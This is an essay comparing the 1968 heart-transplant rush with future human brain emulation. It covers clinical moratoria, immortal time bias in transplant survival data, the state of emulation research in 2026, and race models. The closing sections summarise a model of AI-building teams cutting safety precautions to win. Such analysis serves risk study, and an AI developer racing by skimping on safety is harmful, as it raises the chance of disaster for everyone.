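Fox and Swazey use the term "clinical moratorium" for a suspension, usually temporary, of a new treatment in patients while doctors study its problems. They first developed the concept in a 1970 study of surgery on the heart's mitral valve. In 1923 Elliott Cutler in Boston operated on a girl whose mitral valve had narrowed, and she survived for several years. Nearly all his later patients died soon after surgery, and he gave up the operation by the end of the decade. Henry Souttar operated successfully on one patient in London in 1925, but physicians would not send him another. Surgeons did not take up the operation again in earnest until the late 1940s, when they had better instruments, anesthesia and blood transfusion, and many patients did well.

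Fox and Swazey returned to the idea with a colleague in *Assessing the Artificial Heart* (Swazey, Watkins and Fox, 1986). They wrote that the first results with artificial hearts were very similar to those of many other treatments when doctors first tried them on desperately ill patients. If so, a high death rate followed by a pause would be a common stage in developing risky treatments, and heart transplants would be one example.

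The halt in heart transplants fits the concept of a clinical moratorium in several ways. Surgeons stopped using a new treatment because too many patients died, and many returned to it after others had solved some of its problems. A suspension can count as a clinical moratorium even if nobody orders it. Montreal and Houston each made a deliberate decision to stop, and some surgeons expected to resume within a year or two. Medical Xpress calls the result an "unofficial moratorium".

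The word "moratorium" suggests more agreement than there was. Surgeons never met and agreed to stop, and the only pause that doctors proposed to the whole profession, in March 1968, failed. In 1969 and 1970, people in the field were still asking whether a moratorium had begun, which suggests that there had been no common decision.

The word "moratorium" fits the smallest teams least well. By May 1969, 35 surgeons had each transplanted just one heart. Some may have intended to continue, but many had no program to suspend and did not do a second transplant. There is no record that most of them used the following years to study rejection.

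Fox and Swazey's definition also assumes that doctors study the problems during the pause. The most important work on patients came from Stanford, which had not paused. Shumway's team could test biopsies and adjust its treatment because it still had recipients to treat. The other hospitals waited, and many returned with methods that Stanford had developed. The profession had a moratorium only in the loose sense that most teams gave up separately, for much the same reason, while a few carried on the work that later allowed the others to return.

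## Were the early transplants justified?

An early heart transplant could be justified because it gave the patient a better chance, or because it taught doctors something that helped later patients. The first few operations have a good defense on the second ground, since somebody had to find out how a person would live with another's heart. The roughly 80 transplants of late 1968 are much harder to defend on either ground. Heart transplants now save thousands of people a year, but that does not by itself justify the early ones, because most of the progress came from a few centers, which might have made it without the dozens of other teams.

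### The case for operating

In *La transplantation cardiaque*, Friedberg set strict conditions for a transplant. The patient had to be in the last stage of heart disease, severely disabled, beyond the help of other treatment, and unlikely to live another three months. Even such a patient had something to lose. Only about a third of recipients lived for three months after surgery, so a patient who would have lived that long without it was more likely to lose time than gain it. The minority who did well could gain a year or more, which might still make the gamble reasonable. But the survival of the Soviet candidates who never received a heart suggests that doctors underestimated how long their patients had, which would make the gamble worse.

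Friedberg also calculated survival excluding the patients who died in the first week. Of the others, 55 percent lived for more than three months and 30 percent for more than six. These figures suggest what practiced surgeons might one day achieve, but they overstate the chances of a patient in 1969, who also faced the risk of dying in the first week.

His reasons for continuing were mostly about the future. Kidney transplants had improved with experience, tissue matching would probably get better, and he doubted that doctors could learn to control rejection in people from animal experiments alone. He was partly right about animals. Lower's dogs had developed both acute rejection and the later coronary disease, but their lungs, livers and kidneys were healthy before surgery, so they could not show how a new heart would function in a body damaged by years of heart failure. Surgeons had to learn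 that from patients, but they probably did not need to operate on more than a hundred of them.

Forty years later, in a panel discussion that Cooley and colleagues published, a moderator asked Cooley whether he should have started sooner or waited. He answered that one could argue it both ways. He said that transplants had worked "fairly well in animals", that surgeons had some drugs against rejection, and that nobody really knows about a treatment until patients receive it. He thought 1968 was "probably as opportune a time as any". He described the animal results more favorably than De Bakey had.

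James Young, the cardiologist on the panel, said he would not have run a randomized trial at the time, because the patients were "nearly dead" and all other treatment was futile. Such a trial assigns treatment by chance so that the groups are otherwise similar. Young's objection is strongest if candidates had only days to live, since any recipient who survived for months would then show that the operation worked, and no trial would be needed. But many candidates could live for months without surgery, and four in ten recipients died within a week of it. Doctors did not know whether operating was better than not operating, which is when a trial is most useful.

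A trial need not have wasted any hearts either. When a heart became available and two patients were suitable, doctors could have drawn lots to decide who received it. But a single hospital rarely had two suitable candidates at once, so several hospitals would have had to work together.

Thomas Starzl, a pioneer of liver transplants, was more hostile to such trials. He told the panel that none of the great advances in transplantation had depended on them, and that the trials of cyclosporine, most of them European, had found little difference in survival. Yet in the European kidney trial described earlier, clearly more kidneys were still working after a year with cyclosporine than without it. Starzl's success shows that surgeons could make progress without randomized trials, but not that they could tell which of their operations helped.

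### What recipients knew, and how freely they chose

Washkansky took two minutes to agree to a transplant. In December 1967, an honest surgeon could have told him that nobody had had this operation before, that most animals given heart transplants had died within three months, and that his own heart would soon fail. By May 1969, a surgeon could have given a patient Friedberg's odds of living more than six months, which were about one in five.

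Patients in between had to rely on their surgeons and the newspapers. Barnard did not expect his patients to live for five years, according to Science News' *50 years ago, a pessimistic view for heart transplants* (2018), which draws on a September 1968 issue. A patient who had mainly read about Blaiberg's recovery might have been much more hopeful. Whether surgeons corrected such hopes mattered at least as much as whether the patient consented.

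A person who expects to die within weeks may agree to almost anything, especially if the offer comes from a doctor he depends on. This is a good reason to be careful, but a choice made from fear of death can still be free. People with cancer accept dangerous operations for the same reason, and forbidding them would only take away an option. A patient might also reasonably accept a shorter life if he could breathe comfortably during it, as Blaiberg did for a time.

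False hope is a more serious problem, because a patient cannot weigh a risk that nobody has explained to him. Often the surgeon explained it, and he might have his own reasons for wanting to operate. Somerville's 1969 proposal that several doctors approve each transplant would have helped, at least if some of them had nothing to gain from the operation.

Cooley's first patient, the accountant, had already been through one transplant and about a month of intensive care when his doctors offered him a second. He knew what he was accepting, and understood the operation and the recovery better than almost anyone alive. But he was dying again, he depended on the same team, and he was probably taking large doses of steroids, which can affect the mind.

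His doctors could not have warned him of the most important risk. They had found no antibodies in his blood against the second donor, but both donors carried an antigen he lacked. The first heart may therefore have prepared his immune system to attack the second, and the tests of the time could miss this. He died within days. In *La transplantation cardiaque*, the team gave the short answer "at present, no" to the question of whether a second transplant was possible.

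Infants could not choose, so parents had to decide for Kantrowitz's newborn patient and for the two-month-old baby whose heart and lungs Cooley replaced. The parents faced the same uncertainty as an adult patient, but their child would bear the consequences.

After five transplants, the surgeons in Toronto recommended that a trained psychiatric social worker screen candidates and prepare them mentally. A social worker could also have noticed when a patient misunderstood what a new heart was likely to do for him.

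### What more than 130 cases taught

In his foreword to *La transplantation cardiaque*, Morin credited the surgeons with being the first to observe hearts without nerves in human beings, and with describing the signs of rejection fairly well. He was most fascinated by their discovery that coronary disease appeared in transplanted hearts within months, which fitted his own theory that ordinary coronary disease advances in short bursts.

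Even so, he thought the teams had gathered little objective data and reached few probable conclusions, given how many patients they had treated. They had rarely written a prospective protocol, a plan made beforehand for choosing patients, treating them and measuring the results. They had also rarely reviewed their results critically along the way. Houston's large series had shown that experience alone did not make up for this.

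The five transplants in Toronto show how hard it was to learn without such a plan. The first patient had a poor tissue match. His doctors believed that he was continually rejecting the heart and treated him aggressively, giving him an average of 170 milligrams of the steroid prednisone a day in the first month. He died of viral and fungal pneumonia after seven months, and pathologists found only slight signs of rejection. His doctors may have made the same mistake that Barnard made with Washkansky.

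The fourth and fifth patients were both well matched to their donors and took similar doses of prednisone in the first month, 75 and 82 milligrams a day. The fourth was the man who took up jogging. The fifth died suddenly after seven weeks, and the autopsy showed severe rejection that the laboratory tests had missed. He was the only one of the five who had not received antilymphocyte globulin, so the drug might have saved him. But he was also the only one with a donor of the opposite sex, and his donor had needed drugs for twelve hours to keep up her blood pressure. With only one such patient, it was impossible to tell which of these differences mattered, if any did.

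The Michigan team, by contrast, could not explain its success. All three of its patients were alive and had shown no rejection. The team had removed each patient's thymus, the gland in which T lymphocytes mature, and had given azathioprine, prednisone and anticoagulants. The treatment might have been an important discovery, but all three patients had a disease of the heart muscle, whereas most recipients elsewhere had coronary disease, and each had a fairly close tissue match with the donor. To find out whether removing the thymus helped, several hospitals would have had to do it in some patients and not in others.

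Teams could at least have pooled their results sooner. The American College of Surgeons approved a registry in June 1968, and thirteen teams meeting in Cape Town the next month agreed that one would be useful. But the meeting that settled how the American registry would work did not take place until January 1969, after the busiest year for transplants was over. Bergan and Kayhoe introduced their report on the registry with the warning "We tend to remember our successes and forget our failures," which the kidney surgeon Joseph Murray had written in 1963.

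The registry's organizers kept the forms short so that busy surgeons would fill them in. The forms recorded the number of transplants, their results and how the patients did later, but not the drug schedules, the ways of preserving hearts or the details of tissue matching. Researchers could therefore see that most patients were dying, but not which treatment kept them alive longest. To find that out, they had to ask each team for its own records.

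Morin did not blame individual surgeons for this. He thought a patient's doctor had the right to decide on a transplant, and saw no sign that the surgeons had gone beyond accepted practice. This is a fair defense of many of the individual operations. But a hundred decisions that each made sense for one patient could still add up to a poor experiment, and nobody was responsible for the experiment as a whole.

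### Did a new heart prolong life?

The Houston and Stanford teams thought they could show that their patients had gained time. *Nonparametric Tests of Independence for Censored Data* (Brown, Hollander and Korwar, 1973) summarizes their conclusions. Both teams compared recipients with candidates who died before a heart became available, and found that recipients lived longer. The Houston team nevertheless decided that the extra time did not justify the patients' suffering and the other burdens, and ended its program, while Stanford continued.

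In 1972 the biostatistician Mitchell Gail pointed out that this comparison was badly biased. A candidate could receive a heart only if he lived until one arrived. The recipients were therefore partly selected for having survived the wait, while the candidates who died quickly all ended up in the group without transplants.

Imagine ten patients who would live 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 days after joining a waiting list. Hearts arrive just after day 50 for everyone still alive. The operation is useless, so it neither lengthens nor shortens anyone's life. The five patients who die waiting live for 30 days on average:

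(10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50) ÷ 5 = 30.

The five recipients live for 80:

(60 + 70 + 80 + 90 + 100) ÷ 5 = 80.

The useless operation seems to add 50 days, and even a harmful one could look beneficial. If surgery halved the time each recipient had left after day 50, the recipients would still live 65 days on average, more than twice as long as the others.

Statisticians can avoid this mistake by counting each patient as untreated until the day of surgery and as a recipient afterward. They then compare recipients with untreated patients who joined the list equally long ago. But in the example, they still could not tell whether the operation helped, because no patients are left waiting after day 50.

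The Stanford data had a milder form of the same problem. Bruce Turnbull, Byron Brown and Marie Hu reanalyzed them up to March 1973, when the program had accepted 82 candidates and given 52 of them a heart. According to Brown and colleagues, they found that recipients had survived about as long as expected from the survival of candidates still waiting. They could not tell whether transplants prolonged life, because too few people had lived for long without one. But they found good evidence that the operation did not shorten life much, and that some survivors lived far better than before.

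Wang, Peduzzi and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Methods for Accommodating Immortal Time*, tried several methods on a later version of the data, with 103 candidates, of whom 69 received a heart. Their results are hazard ratios, which compare a recipient's risk of dying at any given time with the risk of a similar candidate without a new heart. A ratio below 1 favors the transplant. The last column gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well:

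| How the analysis treats the wait for a heart | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As time lived with the new heart | 0.19 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Leaves it out for recipients | 0.25 | 0.15–0.42 |
| As time without a new heart | 0.92 | 0.51–1.66 |
| Splits patients into a series of short trials, by when they received a heart | 0.81 | 0.57–1.16 |

By the first two methods, transplants seem to cut the risk of death by four-fifths or three-quarters. The last two methods are much more reliable, and they show no clear benefit. In the third row, the data are consistent with anything from halving the risk to raising it by two-thirds.

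Newer studies also find no clear effect on survival. *Best for which estimand?* (2026) gives hazard ratios between 0.67 and 0.94 for the same patients, and every interval includes no effect. The study also deliberately repeats the old mistake by dividing time into 180-day blocks and counting a recipient as having the new heart from the start of the block in which he received it. This counts 67 of the 69 recipients as having a new heart from their first day, and the hazard ratio falls to 0.24. *Debiased inference for stochastic treatment interventions with survival outcomes* (2026) compares a transplant within the first 30 days with no transplant and finds no significant difference in survival.

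One recent study, *Partial Identification and Inference in Duration Models with Endogenous Censoring* (2021), does find that a transplant lengthened survival, even after allowing for the possibility that patients whom doctors stopped following differed from the rest. But it records only whether a patient ever received a heart, not when, so it doesn't answer Gail's objection.

None of these methods can fully replace a randomized trial. Doctors chose which candidate received a heart, and they may have favored those who looked stronger, which would make the operation seem more effective than it was. They also took a few candidates off the list because they had improved, which could make life without a transplant look better than it was for the rest.

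The case that transplants helped patients became stronger as results improved. By August 1976 Stanford had operated on 109 patients, and Hunt, Rider and colleagues reported one-year survival of 52 percent in *Does cardiac transplantation prolong life and improve its quality?* (1976). Few candidates as sick as those of 1968 would have lived a year with their own hearts. But surgeons in 1968 could not use results from 1976 to justify their operations.

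Gail's criticism of how the surgeons had counted has been useful far beyond heart surgery, and may be one of the most lasting things anyone learned from the early transplants. Statisticians now call the mistake immortal time bias, because anyone who received a heart must have survived the wait for it. *Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology* (2008) traces its discovery to the heart transplant studies and describes how it later made several ordinary medicines look extremely effective.

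### Could fewer centers have learned as much?

Surgeons had transplanted about 25 hearts by 9 July 1968. Suppose they had all stopped then and followed their patients for six months. If six of the 25 had survived, the surgeons could have been confident that most recipients would die within six months, because if half really lived that long, the chance of so few survivors would be less than 1 percent. They would have known this by January 1969, about when most teams in fact began to lose confidence, but with some 80 fewer operations.

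Such a pause would also have had drawbacks. Petrus Smith received his heart that September, and at least some of the other patients from late 1968 lived more than a year. Having a variety of teams was also somewhat useful, because the Michigan team might not have tried removing the thymus if a few centers had agreed on one treatment. But doctors learn little from trying different treatments unless they compare the results, and most teams had too few patients to do that.

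In Cooley and colleagues, John Fung, a transplant surgeon at the Cleveland Clinic, defended the surgeons' boldness. If they had advanced step by step, he said, the field would probably not be "even a tenth as far along". He may be right about the first operations, since Shumway had spent years on careful experiments and still had not operated on a patient when Barnard did. His argument is less convincing for the rush that followed, because Stanford made most of the later progress.

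Choosing the right centers in advance would have been hard. A rule that admitted only teams whose dogs had lived for a long time would have favored Stanford and excluded Barnard. Yet Clark and colleagues put eighteen-month survival among Stanford's first 29 patients at 37 percent, and about the same share of Barnard's first ten lived that long.

A better rule would have required each center to promise, before its first transplant, to treat a series of patients, follow a written protocol and report every death. Nobody would have had to guess which surgeons were best, and a hospital that wanted to do only one transplant could have sent its patient elsewhere.

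Stanford's much better survival seems to support such a rule, but we can't infer from it what would have happened if other hospitals had sent their patients to Shumway. His team was selective and might have turned many of them down. In addition, about half of its first 29 transplants took place after June 1969, when doctors everywhere knew more and most teams had stopped.

The waiting list may also have improved Stanford's survival figures, because Gail's bias can affect comparisons between hospitals as well as between patients. Half of Stanford's recipients waited 26 days or more for a heart, and the weakest candidates died while waiting. A hospital that found donors within days would have operated on some of the patients whom Stanford lost before surgery. Its recipients would then have died sooner, even if its doctors were just as good.

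Stanford had some of the best results in the world, yet statisticians still cannot show from its early data that a new heart prolonged life. Elsewhere, a recipient's chance of surviving a year was less than half as good. Unless the smaller teams' patients were much sicker to begin with, the average one probably gained no time from the operation and may well have lost some.

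## How close is anyone to emulating a human brain, and who is trying?

At the end of 2026, nobody has the means to emulate a human brain, or even a fly's, whereas in 1968 any hospital that did open-heart surgery had almost everything it needed to transplant a heart. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem. It divides the work into recording what the neurons do in a living brain, mapping how they connect, and building a model that runs.

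They also distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the brain, at a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style well, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory, or report that it had none.

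### Recording, mapping and modeling

The table shows how far researchers have come in four species, according to Zanichelli and colleagues:

| | Worm | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 300 | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Most recorded at once | About 150 | Tens of thousands | About 1 million | Hundreds |
| Share of brain mapped | All | All | 0.2% | 0.00007% |
| Best-known models | Crawls in a zigzag | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming | About 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex in detail | 86 billion neurons with guessed wiring |

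To record brain activity in small animals, researchers usually alter the neurons genetically so that they glow when active, and film them through a microscope. Nobody has recorded 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and the films are often too slow to catch each time a neuron fires. In a mouse, light scatters so much that the microscope cannot show individual cells more than about 1.5 millimeters down. In humans, doctors have to use electrodes. In one study, they inserted fine probes into eight patients during brain surgery and recorded 596 neurons, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain.

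Mapping has no such limit, because researchers work on preserved tissue and can take as long as they like. They cut the tissue into slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The largest human sample mapped this way is a cubic millimeter removed during epilepsy surgery. The software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million connections, but the first release included only 104 cells that experts had checked, and each took more than three and a half hours to check. At current speeds, photographing a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

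The model closest to human size comes from Fudan University in Shanghai, where researchers simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. As Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer*, this was much less than an emulation. The team had no wiring map, so it estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and MRI cannot show single cells. It also gave each neuron about 600 connections, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain. The model ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to simulate. The experiment showed that computers can nearly handle a network of this size, but it did not show that the network would think.

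Researchers have had the worm's wiring map since 1986, but nobody has emulated a worm. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the map predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they are not connected to. Since nobody can record a whole human brain, researchers would have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. They do not yet know how to do this, and hope to learn from small animals in which they can measure everything.

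### The fly that Eon Systems called an upload

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fruit fly. The fly walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae when dust collects on them, and then eats. Eon's chief executive called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026).

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained that the team had combined existing models. The main one, a model of the fly's brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals as a charge that slowly leaks away, and fires if the charge gets high enough. Another group had built the virtual body, which has 87 joints.

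The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When a leg touches sugar or dust lands on an antenna, the program activates the matching sensory neurons, and the activity spreads through the brain model. The program then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body and turns their activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "turn". Separate controllers, trained to imitate how real flies walk, move the legs, which changes what the fly senses next.

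Critics objected that the brain model contributed little to the simulated fly's behavior. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn such commands into leg movements. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon simulated none of these neurons. It argues that the video would have looked much the same if a short program had replaced the brain model: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk.

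Eon concedes much of this in its own account. The team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron should affect the body, and the visual activity shown in the video had little influence on what the fly did. Hunger, hormones and learning were largely missing. Andregg acknowledged that the fly could not form long-term memories, because the strength of its connections never changed.

Andregg also wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". This figure appears to come from Shiu's earlier tests of the brain model without a body, in which 91 percent of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. If so, it does not measure how well the virtual fly behaves. (Shiu worked on Eon's fly and is also one of the authors of the 2025 survey.)

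In *The digital sphinx*, researchers at the University of Washington responded to Eon by connecting a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and training a network between the two until the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so realistic walking is poor evidence that the brain behind it is the right one. The reviewers found this warning useful but noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so their wiring might have supplied a real rhythm for the steps. They also noted that the team had not tried shuffled wiring for comparison. The experiment also differed from Eon's, which used ready-made controllers for walking. The warning still applies to any brain model that people judge mainly by a video.

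Some of the criticism came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes it, published *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* and asked the field to agree on what would count as success.

### New maps of flies and fish

Researchers have since published maps that include the fly's nerve cord, which Eon had to leave out. One, published in *Nature* in June 2026, covers the fly's entire nervous system. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that this map challenges the idea that the brain controls behavior centrally, because many local circuits share control. This makes Eon's omission of the nerve cord more serious.

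In September, Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord after a decade of work. With more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). A future virtual fly could use such a map instead of ready-made walking controllers, though its makers would still have to find out how strongly the neurons affect each other.

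Researchers may learn more from a young zebrafish, which is transparent, so they can film its brain while it is alive and map the same brain afterward. Schons writes that a team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one fish this way, and that the work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Januszewski and Jain report that a preliminary version of a dataset combining neural activity and wiring is now public, but that modeling the human brain remains out of reach.

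### Stanford's digital twin

On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. Researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain recordings from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them. The investor Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are paying for it, with a further gift from Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford would not disclose the amount, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, which runs the project, wants to predict brain activity and speed up the search for treatments.

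This would not be an emulation. The team will use MRI, which measures blood flow averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons, and magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's weak magnetic fields. Neither can show which neuron connects to which. During training, the computer predicts a recording, compares it with the real one, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. These numbers do not have to correspond to actual neurons or connections.

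A similar model already exists for part of the mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how a team trained it on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. It could then predict how neurons would respond to films the mice had not seen. The researchers used the same core for eight mice and retrained only the outer parts of the model for each animal, so the core could not be a copy of any one mouse's wiring.

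Stanford's model might likewise learn to predict how a particular person's brain responds to a film, but it could not recover a childhood memory that never affected the recordings. It would share this limit with the language model trained on a diary, though it would have far more data about the brain.

### Who wants to emulate a human brain

Eon Systems has stated this goal openly. Andregg wants emulations that feel like the original person, keep that person's memories and values, and think fast enough to keep up with superintelligent AI. Other groups may share the goal, but most of the well-known projects aim at something more limited:

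| Group | Stated aim | Dates | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems | Human uploading, with a mouse emulation first | Mouse within two years of March 2026 | No figure in its March announcements |
| Stanford Digital Brain Project | Predict human brain activity, help find treatments | Five years from 2026 | Private donors, amount undisclosed |
| US National Institutes of Health | Scan 1/30 of a mouse brain, then build the means to map all of it | 2028 and 2033 | Public |
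| E11 Bio, a nonprofit | Make whole mouse maps affordable | "Coming years" | Not stated |
| SYNAPSE, a group of Asia-Pacific laboratories | X-ray map of a whole human brain, too coarse to show synapses | Not stated | Not stated |

TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* gives the date for Eon's mouse and calls it ambitious. That is an understatement, because the National Institutes of Health plan to have only the infrastructure for a complete map of the mouse brain by 2033, and an emulation would need much more than a map.

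These groups depend on each other more than they compete. Eon's fly used a wiring map, a brain model and a body that other scientists had published, and Google works with Janelia and Harvard. There is little sign so far that groups are racing each other to run the first human emulation. But Eon describes its mission as "an engineering sprint, not a decades-long research program", and it has a reason to hurry because it believes humans will need emulations to keep up with AI.

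### Cost and timing

Schons, who led the 2025 survey, gives one of the most detailed recent forecasts. He thinks that, given about $100 million, researchers could emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

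He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and a human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, which would move it to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. His budget seems to assume that prices will keep falling, because he estimates a first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices.

The first human model Schons expects would be a generic human brain without a particular person's memories, because researchers would have to combine data from many brains. It would not be a whole brain emulation in the strict sense, and he considers copying an individual far more speculative.

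Forecasts in this field can change quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for the images, plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million might be enough. Researchers can soak brain tissue in a gel that swells it to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show the connections. E11 Bio can give each neuron its own color, which makes it easier to follow. Google's AI program PATHFINDER reduces the human correction work about eightyfold.

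Schons nevertheless doubts that AI will bring a human emulation much closer. He writes that AI will speed up some steps enormously, but the work has dozens of steps that depend on each other, and many involve living animals or preserved tissue. It still takes time for chemicals to soak in and for microscopes to scan.

This argument is good for the laboratory work but weaker for the rest. Correcting the tracing was by far the largest cost in the 2023 estimate for the mouse, and AI may already have removed most of that cost. Schons allows only for errors that make emulation later or more expensive, and it would be reasonable to allow for some in the other direction too. AI might, for example, help researchers work out how a neuron behaves from its structure, which they cannot do just by buying more microscopes.

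## Would rival groups rush into human brain emulation?

Forty surgical teams attempted heart transplants within eighteen months. If a first human emulation costs tens of billions of dollars, that many groups will not attempt one so quickly, though a few rich groups might still compete to be first. Once one succeeded, others could copy its files far more easily than surgeons could copy Barnard's operation.

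### Which conditions of 1968 would return

In 1968 a surgeon could read how to transplant a heart and already had the heart-lung machine needed to do it. Nobody could write such instructions for an emulation today, because researchers do not know what one must include. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, supporting cells called glia, ion concentrations and the rules by which connections between neurons change, and say only experiments can show which of these matter. But once one group found out, others could read the answer in a paper.

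Whether rival groups would also have the equipment depends on which requirement for emulation is met last. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated 100,000 random scenarios for when three requirements would be met: powerful enough computers, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Computers came last in 56 percent of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

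If computing power is the last requirement to be met, running the first human emulation will cost between a million and a billion dollars, and people will have had plenty of warning from animal emulations. If neuroscience is last, powerful computers will already be common, and a breakthrough could come suddenly in a field that most people had stopped watching. In many of the scenarios where neuroscience is last, a million dollars would pay for several emulations at once, sometimes hundreds, and in extreme cases billions.

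Sandberg warns that his results mostly combine his own guesses. When he used an older set of data on computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51 percent of the scenarios. Events since 2014 also suggest that neuroscience will come last. Existing computers could run the Fudan simulation, but nobody has emulated even the worm, although researchers have its wiring map. Computers could still come last if an accurate emulation needs much more detail than Fudan gave its neurons.

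In *Whole brain emulation*, 80,000 Hours is more reassuring. It expects researchers to emulate simple animals such as the roundworm before humans, which would give society some time to prepare, though how much would depend on how long the step from worm to human takes. Scanning a human brain would probably take years and be hard to hide, so a completely unexpected human emulation is unlikely unless a detailed scan already exists.

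Finding subjects would probably be easier than in 1968. Heart surgeons needed a dying patient and a suitable donor for each operation, whereas a group could run one brain scan as often as it liked. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends a first subject of suitable age with no brain injury or mental disorder. Many people die of diseases that leave the brain intact, and some would probably agree to be scanned in the hope of living on. But the paper also asks whether an emulation would have to honor a contract it did not sign.

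A group attempting the first human brain emulation may not need outside approval. US federal rules on human research protect living people, so they might cover neither the dead donor nor the program. Heart surgeons depended on cardiologists to send them patients and on hospitals to let them operate, but a company with a scan and its own computers would need neither. It would need investors to get that far, and they could set conditions on the billions they put up, though they may also want quick results.

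The first human emulation would make its creators famous, as the first heart transplant made Barnard famous. Other groups might then look for smaller firsts, such as the first emulation in their country or the first that recognizes its family.

Signs of failure could take even longer to appear than they did in heart patients. An emulation might talk sensibly on its first day even if its makers had got its learning rules wrong. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a hypothetical emulation that behaves like a human for thirty seconds and then slowly diverges. If it ran at 1/120 of normal speed, as the Fudan simulation did, a problem that took a month of its own time to develop would appear after about ten years. Until then, other groups would have seen only the first conversation. A company could also keep a bad result secret, whereas newspapers reported the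 deaths of heart recipients.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects caution among teams trying to build the first AI. According to the paper, the model also applies to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a capability c, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of

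c − s.

The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Skill decides the race if μ is large, but a team can win by skimping on safety if μ is small.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

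Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the point at which no team could do better by changing its safety level alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses

s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. In a race where teams already take less than full precautions, doubling their number halves the precautions each one takes.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, in two example races. In the fierce race, enmity is at its maximum and cutting corners can make up for any lack of skill (e = 1, μ = 1). In the milder race, enmity is half as strong and skill matters much more (e = 0.5, μ = 5).

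| What each team knows | Fierce, 2 teams | Fierce, 5 teams | Milder, 2 teams | Milder, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is the milder race in which each team knows only its own capability. In that race, only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak than with fewer.

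In these examples, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about each other, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind gives up precautions to stay ahead. Emulation groups would know a good deal about each other, since many publish their maps and models. But they also rely on each other's work, which suggests that enmity between them is low. Armstrong and colleagues found that lower enmity always reduces the risk.

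The model may be too optimistic about emulation because it assumes that a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else. If a group hurried and its emulation suffered, the group might lose only money and reputation, and so have less reason to be careful.

The teams in the model also differ only in capability, so the most capable one always wins. But in 1967, Barnard operated before Shumway, who was better prepared. Legal risks and luck with donors were part of the reason, but a group can also beat a better one by being more willing to take risks.

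### One optimist is enough for a first attempt

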